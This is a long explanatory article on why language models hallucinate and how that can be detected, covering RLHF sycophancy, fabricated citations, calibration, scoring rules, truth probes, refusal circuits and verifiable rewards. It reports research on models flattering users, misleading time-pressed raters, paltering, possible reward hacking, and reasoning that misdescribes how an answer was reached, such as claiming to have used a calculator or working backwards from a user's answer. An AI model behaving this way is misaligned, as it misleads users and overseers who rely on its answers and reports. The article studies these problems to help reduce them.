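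Ratings therefore don't always push a model towards flattery. Because the answers were written for the study, the 30 to 40 per cent figure measures the reward models' preferences, not how often an assistant flatters its users.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to identify which beliefs are false, which adds a standard that the ratings lacked.

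### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters who care only about the truth can still approve a falsehood if they cannot check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured correctness and human approval separately. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

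The experiment, which became a standard example of RLHF going wrong, had a faulty setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs. The training code cut the passages to about 480 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed, and the reward model did not receive the passage. When they corrected these faults in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

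The original result still illustrates a narrower point, that a reward that doesn't depend on the passage cannot teach a model to track it. The model can only improve how convincing it sounds. Ratings from real people sometimes have a similar problem, because raters rarely have time to read a long source.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating for user satisfaction, 48 per cent more than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Unverified claims are ungrounded output. A test that checked only whether each statement was true would not catch paltering.

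### Invented citations

A fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models invent references for that reason. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi pre-registered four experiments, publicly committing to the predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

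The 900 questions covered US case law, academic literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third asked for works that do not exist. The answers came from twelve open-weight checkpoints, which were versions of three models saved after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and at the end of post-training.

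The first experiment compared the stages and found that, on the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 per cent for base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage. This rise was not significantly steeper than the rise for well-known works, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to have memorised it. A second analysis, with fifteen checkpoints and more statistical power, found a rise from 8.1 to 44.8 per cent, again with no steeper rise for obscure works.

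The starting figure is low because base models seldom cite anything, not because they are careful. One gave a citation in only 5.3 per cent of its answers.

The second experiment kept each model fixed and changed the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent in post-trained models and fell from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent in base models. The gap between the two groups widened by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The fabrication rate in post-trained models was 28.4 points lower with that prompt than with the request for citations.

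The gap still widened by 41.5 points with fifteen checkpoints, but the one base model added, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models do. The evidence that asking for citations increases fabrication in post-trained models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces fabrication in base models.

The third experiment used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for a sign of fabrication inside one small model. A probe trained on general true and false statements did not separate real citations from invented ones, scoring 0.434 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about whether a citation was real, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

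In the fourth experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple judge that was given only surface features of citations, such as their number and whether their format looked right. It ranked the final model's answer above the base model's in 85.8 per cent of pairs, but in only 51.6 per cent of pairs with equal numbers of citations. A carelessly designed reward could therefore favour the models that fabricate more, because they cite more.

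None of this proves that reward causes fabrication, as Naboulsi acknowledges. The study compared finished checkpoints and never varied the reward. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources when it has none will invent some, whatever it was rewarded for.

The timing also weakens the reward explanation, because most of the rise had already appeared after fine-tuning on examples, a stage at which the model imitates text and nobody scores its answers. The percentages are rough because an automated judge classified most of the citations. In a hand-checked sample, Naboulsi agreed with the judge on 78 per cent of the citations it had classified as fabricated.

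### Calibration after post-training

Unlike cross-entropy training, a reward for right answers does not train a model to match its probabilities to the frequencies. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has a 40 per cent chance. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so the reward pushes the probability of that answer towards 1. If that probability is then read as the model's confidence, the model is overconfident.

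Comparisons between training methods mostly fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base model Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than a version further trained by *direct preference optimisation*. This method learns from rated pairs without a separate reward model.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a small Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning and measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Further training on examples reduced the error to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning produced models about 3 per cent more accurate than fine-tuning on examples did, but barely improved calibration.

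However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can significantly degrade calibration, and suggests that this happens because fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of prompts less diverse. By contrast, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance* found that fine-tuning improved calibration, even on unfamiliar data. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traced two families of models through post-training and found that probabilities were already becoming more extreme at the fine-tuning stage.

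The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. Their confidence therefore depends partly on who gave the answer, which doesn't affect whether it is right.

Kalai and colleagues observe that post-training reduces both calibration and hallucination, so worse calibration does not have to mean more hallucination. In the earlier example of the ten birthdays, the assistant that abstained about the two missing dates was also miscalibrated. Conversely, a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer zero confidence has no calibration error.

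### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked for a birthday it has never encountered. Its expected scores are

$$\text{guess a date: } \tfrac{1}{365} \times 1 + \tfrac{364}{365} \times 0 \approx 0.0027$$
$$\text{"I don't know": } 0$$

Kalai and colleagues prove the general version as Observation 1 of the *Nature* article. If a question has finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, some answer has a nonzero chance of being correct. The expected score for giving that answer is above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

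A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75 per cent with a penalty of 3, and above 90 per cent with a penalty of 9.

Few influential tests have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even its marking scheme could give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, as an unhelpful response, but 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

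Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks shape models indirectly, because developers choose data and methods that raise the scores. This is plausible, but the evidence is more direct when the marking scheme is used as the training reward. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while a three-level reward that scored abstention between a right and a wrong answer preserved it.

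This happens because the training method generates several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and another hallucinates, a right-or-wrong reward gives them the same score, so training does not favour the abstention. The three-level reward gives the abstention a higher score than the hallucination.

The same mechanism can make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) points out that when every response in a group is either wrong or an abstention, training favours abstention if it earns any more reward than an error. Such groups are common early in training, so a model can end up declining questions it might have learned to answer.

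The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. In these experiments, models learned to abstain about as often as the marking scheme made worthwhile, which is not always as often as a user would want.

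### Telling the model how it will be marked

Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* tests, which state the marking scheme in the question. A model can then guess if a wrong answer loses no marks and abstain if it loses many.

In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models, using SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

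They began with the ordinary questions, which don't mention marking. They published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions follow from these, to within a point or two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
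|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by about two thirds but also lowered the model's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who chose methods by accuracy alone would reject the check for all four models.

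When the question included the marking scheme, the check raised every score. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The check also improved accuracy slightly when errors carried no penalty. In that condition, the instructions prohibited abstaining, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

Even when the models were not told about the penalty, all four scored higher on the ordinary questions with the check than without it. Stating the penalty helps because models can adjust to it. Without any check, and with a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 when the penalty was hidden to 0.18 when it was stated, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

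The models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for errors in ordinary conversation. An assistant therefore has to judge how much an error would matter, and an open-rubric test does not measure that ability.

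### Can a model withhold an answer?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives cannot solve the problem. At each step, they say, a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) computes a continuation of the text, and it has no mechanism for withholding one. "I don't know" is just another continuation, learned from contexts where such sentences occur. A low probability indicates that a continuation has little precedent in the training text, which is not the same as recognizing that the facts are missing. On their view, rewards can make the model produce "I don't know" more often but cannot give it a basis for doing so when appropriate.

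Their evidence comes from tests of a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answers against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when it can't validate one. On questions about US rivers and about philosophers, the program let no false answers through, whereas prompting and fine-tuning had left some. This shows that a checker with access to the facts can stop false answers in the areas its database covers, but not that a model needs a checker to abstain selectively.

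A model that writes "I don't know" has produced text but has not given the user a false answer, so for the purposes of hallucination it has withheld an answer. Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on two smaller OpenAI models. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini gave no answer 63.2 per cent of the time, and the older o4-mini only 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate, answering 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly against 20.6 per cent for o4-mini, but it answered only 20.8 per cent wrongly, against 76.8 per cent. An earlier OpenAI comparison that they cite shows the same pattern, with abstention rates of 52 and 1 per cent.

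When GPT-5-mini was instructed to make its best guess, its rate of non-answers fell to 1.5 per cent. The model could therefore give or withhold answers depending on the stated marking scheme.

GPT-5-mini also abstained selectively, mostly declining questions that it would have got wrong. On the ordinary questions, it was right about 43 per cent of the time when it answered. When told to guess, it answered a further 61.7 per cent of the questions, but its overall accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, only about 9 per cent of the added guesses were right.

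Training can produce the same selectivity. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained until researchers trained it further with a reward based on checking its answers against retrieved documents. It then abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5 per cent of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It would otherwise have answered most of these questions wrongly, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms.

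Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that such abstentions are still learned responses to surface cues, such as an unfamiliar name, and the figures are compatible with that. An unfamiliar name is evidence that an answer is likely to be wrong, so a model that relies on it has some basis for abstaining. But the cue would fail on a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life, where the name is familiar and the answer is missing from the training text.

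## Can a model check its own output?

GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, so something in its computation must have differed between those questions and the ones it could answer. The difference may have been just an unfamiliar name. Researchers have searched models for better signals that vary with whether a particular answer is right. Such a signal must also be able to change the model's output to work as a check.

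### Self-rated confidence

The simplest possible check uses the probability that a model gives to its own answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Tokens in correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90 and tokens in incorrect ones about 0.86, but the two groups overlapped heavily, and some invented answers averaged about 0.95. Token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. After "The award went to", for example, a name that is common in similar sentences can have a high probability even if that person never won.

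Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge it. They used the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence and called this P(True). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format, and P(True) worked encouragingly well on a range of other tasks. It improved when the model could compare many of its own answers before judging one of them.

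They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that "I know" the answer, called P(IK). P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, as it should if it tracks whether the model has the information it needs. However, it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

Post-training often worsens calibration, so the 2022 results may not hold for current assistants. Self-rating also has a weakness that better calibration would not remove, because the same network produces both the answer and the rating. If a model's training text mostly repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, the model may well give the myth as its answer and then rate it as true.

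### Probes for truth

A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. To train one, researchers feed the model statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". For each statement they record the activity at the last token, usually at one of the later *layers*, or stages of processing. Models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activity can reflect the whole statement. The record is a long list of numbers, $h$, which a linear probe converts into a probability:

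$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the result is high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a *truth direction*, because moving the activity along it raises the probe's estimate. Some probes use a small neural network instead of this formula. Training either kind of probe doesn't change the language model.

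In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated an early experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained probes on statements about several topics, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and tested them on a topic left out of training. Their probes of Meta's LLaMA 30b correctly classified 69 to 97 per cent of the statements, depending on the topic and layer.

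They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts had been above 80 per cent, but on the negated versions it was 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. After they retrained the probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy still reached only 53 to 60 per cent. A probe would fail this way if it responded to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together and largely ignored the "not".

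More varied training might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more general objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those are mostly statements that everyone accepts. For such statements, "true" and "true and commonly believed" always coincide, so a probe that detects the second property gets a perfect score. They compare the probe to an image classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand, which may classify a cow on a beach as a camel. The myth about the brain, which is commonly believed but false, is a similar case for the probe.

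The problem also affects statements that the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third state, in which a model's training supports neither a statement nor its negation. A probe with only two labels must label such statements true or false, and may do so with high confidence. This is a serious fault in a hallucination detector, because many hallucinations concern facts that the model never learned.

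### Do probes carry over to new topics?

Some early evidence was more favourable. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple, unambiguous statements and found that larger models had a more abstract representation of truth, which applied across topics and sentence structures. Later studies disagree about how widely this representation applies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and concludes that models have several irreconcilable representations of truth.

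Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's accuracy depends partly on which layer it reads and how much work the model must do to judge the statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 of 32. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they classified almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers they classified both kinds of sentence well. Layer choice cannot fully explain the earlier failure on negations that Levinstein and Herrmann reported, because they used late layers. Probes were much less reliable when the model had to count or calculate, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece", followed by six cities.

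Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. To collect those answers, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a user biography that claimed expertise and endorsed a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched.

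A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind, including the sycophantic answers. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe's training data was too narrow to find. This weakens the case for irreconcilable representations, but users still can't train a detector on kinds of error they haven't foreseen.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises a further possibility, that a probe picks up what a person mentioned in the text would believe. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this and two other substitutes for truth by setting each against it:

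- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, 11, is in square brackets, while the right answer, 13, is in round ones.

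Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. At least some of the failures were therefore due to narrow training data and can be fixed with better data.

Even so, the new probe's success is little evidence that it can detect ordinary hallucination. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect falsehoods that the model would normally avoid, so they discarded every question that the default assistant answered wrongly. The assistant's usual answer was therefore correct on every remaining question, and the tests cannot show whether the probe would flag a usual answer that is false.

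To check a model's output, a probe has to tell the model's own right answers from its wrong ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to do this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. To remove some misleading cues, they labeled each answer by adding the word "True" or "False", and trained the probe to predict whether the label was right. Long answers, for example, might be wrong more often, but length alone no longer helps the probe, because each answer is equally likely to get the right or the wrong label.

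Without further training, the probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval, a second set of questions, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. These scores are better than chance, but a probe that scores 0.57 ranks a wrong answer above a right one 43 per cent of the time. All three models had only two to three billion parameters, so larger models might give clearer signals.

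A probe can also do well by using features of the question. For example, questions about recent events are harder for a model and usually mention a year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers that had only information about the question, such as its wording, length and topic. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness was at most 3 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin in a similar comparison on PopQA was about 25 points.

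The larger margin may come from post-training. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other models in the study describe nothing similar. The comparison involves too few models to establish the cause, but it suggests that learning to predict text doesn't automatically produce a signal of correctness.

### Known names and default refusals

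Probes show what information someone can extract from a model, while other research looks for signals that the model itself uses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with *sparse autoencoders*, tools that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large set. They prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

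Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For instance, "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song, activated the unknown-name feature. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

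The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. Gemma 2 answers factual questions partly through *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Certain heads copy facts from the position of the name, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to that position. Features found in the base model also changed refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

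In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, the route from an unfamiliar name to a refusal has several steps. Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name that the model doesn't recognise:

1. The format of a user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. Refusal is therefore the default.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
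3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model apologises.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, the name also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name more or less random sports, including chess.

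Because this suppression tracks familiarity with a name, it can also produce an invented answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. Weakening those features enough made the model decline. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

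This account is incomplete. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than naturally occurring activity.

Not all models refuse by default. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer unless something prompts it to refuse. It refused 147 of the 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Most of the refusals began by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff, so a date in the question seems to have triggered them more than a missing fact did.

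Kazei then pushed the model's activity towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. With a strong enough push, nearly every response began like a refusal, but only about 30 per cent ended as one. The rest gave an answer after words such as "As of". Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and hardly affected correct answers. The signal controlled how a response began, but had little to do with whether the model could supply the fact.

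Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, refusing 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default. If so, the refusal mechanism in one model is weak evidence about how another model refuses, even when their refusals are worded similarly.

### Agreement across samples

A method that needs no access to the model's internals is to ask the same question several times. *Semantic entropy*, the measure proposed in the *Nature* article that described the two answers about sotorasib, puts this into numbers. A program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" count together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

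$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups. Four hypothetical sets of ten answers show what the measure can detect:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, ten times | 0 |
| What does sotorasib target? | G12C five times, G12D five times | 0.69 |
| What does PGGB stand for? | Ten different expansions | 2.30 |
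| How much of the brain do humans use? | Ten per cent, ten times | 0 |

The measure flags the guesses about PGGB and sotorasib, but it gives the myth about the brain the same score as the capital of France. As Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, such methods detect inconsistency, so they miss errors that a model makes consistently. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried has the same limit, since the model had judged its two answers to agree in each of the errors that remained.

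Agreement among a model's answers can also make matters worse if another program relies on it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* warns that stable answers can look well supported when they reflect only the model's internal coherence. Sampling a model again to confirm its answer can resemble Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of the morning paper to confirm the first.

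Semantic entropy is poor at detecting unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions with no definitive answer, passages that lacked the information needed, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Semantic entropy separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that a passage without the answer may still contain one plausible wrong answer, which the model gives every time.

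### Rereading, longer reasoning and introspection

A model can correct an error on a second look when it uses information that the first attempt left unused. Spelling out DEEPSEEK gave DeepSeek-R1 letters it could count, and Kadavath and colleagues improved models' ratings of their own answers by giving them other candidate answers to compare. Neither method would recover a birthday that was missing from the training text. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer unanswerable questions, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

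Written reasoning can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity matched the steps it wrote down when it had to find the square root of 0.64. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and its activity showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand. The model worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. When researchers changed that answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The reasoning was tracking the user's claim, though it looked like a check of the user's work. On the square root, a suggested answer did not change the result.

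Experiments on *introspection* test whether a model can report its own internal state. But a model can often give a plausible report from the prompt alone, for example by treating an obscure-looking name as unknown. Kazei cites 2026 work by Singh and colleagues that traced better-than-chance performance on introspection tests to the prompt.

Ferrando and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the question fixed and changing the model's internal activity. They asked Gemma 2 to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew a particular name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature made it more likely for unknown ones. Since the wording had not changed, the features must have influenced the answer. But the influence was slight, and without intervention the model favoured "yes" even for names it did not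 know, so its answer was a poor guide to the internal signal.

### From a signal to a check

Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's own views, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. Levinstein and Herrmann use this example to explain why a successful probe doesn't show that a model has beliefs. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activity to represent a property such as truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. (Some philosophers deny that models represent propositions at all, in which case no pattern could represent one as true.)

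Most experiments with probes test only whether a model's activity contains certain information. Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses that information, by shifting its activity along the truth directions they had found. Shifts along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifts along the general direction slightly reduced performance. A model may therefore encode a general distinction between true and false without using it to choose its answers.

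A check needs more than use, since a signal can influence an answer and still be too weak to change it. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with the *commit–abstain margin*, which they compute before the model has written anything:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so at a temperature of 1 the leading answer token was about 26 times as likely as the leading abstention token. Across the ten models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6 per cent of the time.

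The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' activity contained information about whether a question had an answer. But the margin favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

A model's scores are sums of contributions from its components, so Nguyen and colleagues could trace which components mattered. In a typical model, about 5 per cent of them largely determined the margin between answering and abstaining. Components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstention tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that had built up.

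Making the abstention components up to three times as strong cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent of answerable questions. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Strengthening the components that promoted answering almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. In these models, the abstention signals could correct close cases but could not reliably override a strong tendency to answer.

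Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier on the same components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. It also improved on the models' decisions on two sets of questions not used in its training. The models' activity thus contained enough information to make better decisions than the models did, but the classifier had to learn to use it from the researchers' labels of which questions had answers.

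## What changes when output is checked against something outside the model?

An *outside checker* automatically supplies verdicts like the labels that Nguyen and colleagues' classifier learned from. It might be a set of tests that runs a program, or a registry used to check whether a name is listed.

Developers can use a checker while training a model or when the model answers users. In training, the checker's result serves as the reward, which makes accepted answers more likely, but the checker doesn't run when a user later asks a question. If a checker runs when the model answers users, it examines the answer to the user's own question, and a program can reject that answer or have the model try again. For example, if the owner of a software package withdrew it overnight, a model trained last month would still recommend it this morning, but a program that looked up every recommended package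 would catch the mistake.

### Verifiable rewards

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model of RLHF with an automatic check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the mistakes these checks make, reports that DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular and that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

Suppose a model is asked for the probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and the answer key contains "1/2". The model writes eight responses. Three end in "1/2", one ends in "0.5", and four end in wrong answers such as "1/4". A simple checker compares each final answer with the key, character by character. It gives a reward of 1 to the three responses ending in "1/2" and 0 to the other five, including the one ending in "0.5".

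As in the experiments on rewarding abstention, training then reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each reward $r_i$ as follows:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each "1/2" response has an advantage, $A_i$, of 1.29 and every other response has an advantage of −0.77. Training therefore discourages the correct answer "0.5" as strongly as the wrong answer "1/4". If the checker had counted 0.5 as equal to 1/2, the four correct responses would each have had an advantage of 1 and the four wrong ones an advantage of −1.

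After this training, the model's output tracks the checker's verdict. If the answer key had contained "1/4" by mistake, the same procedure would have trained the model to answer 1/4. The checker also evaluates only the final answer, so a response that reaches 1/2 by faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

### What the model learns from a checker's mistakes

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If its mistakes are otherwise random, right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

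$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

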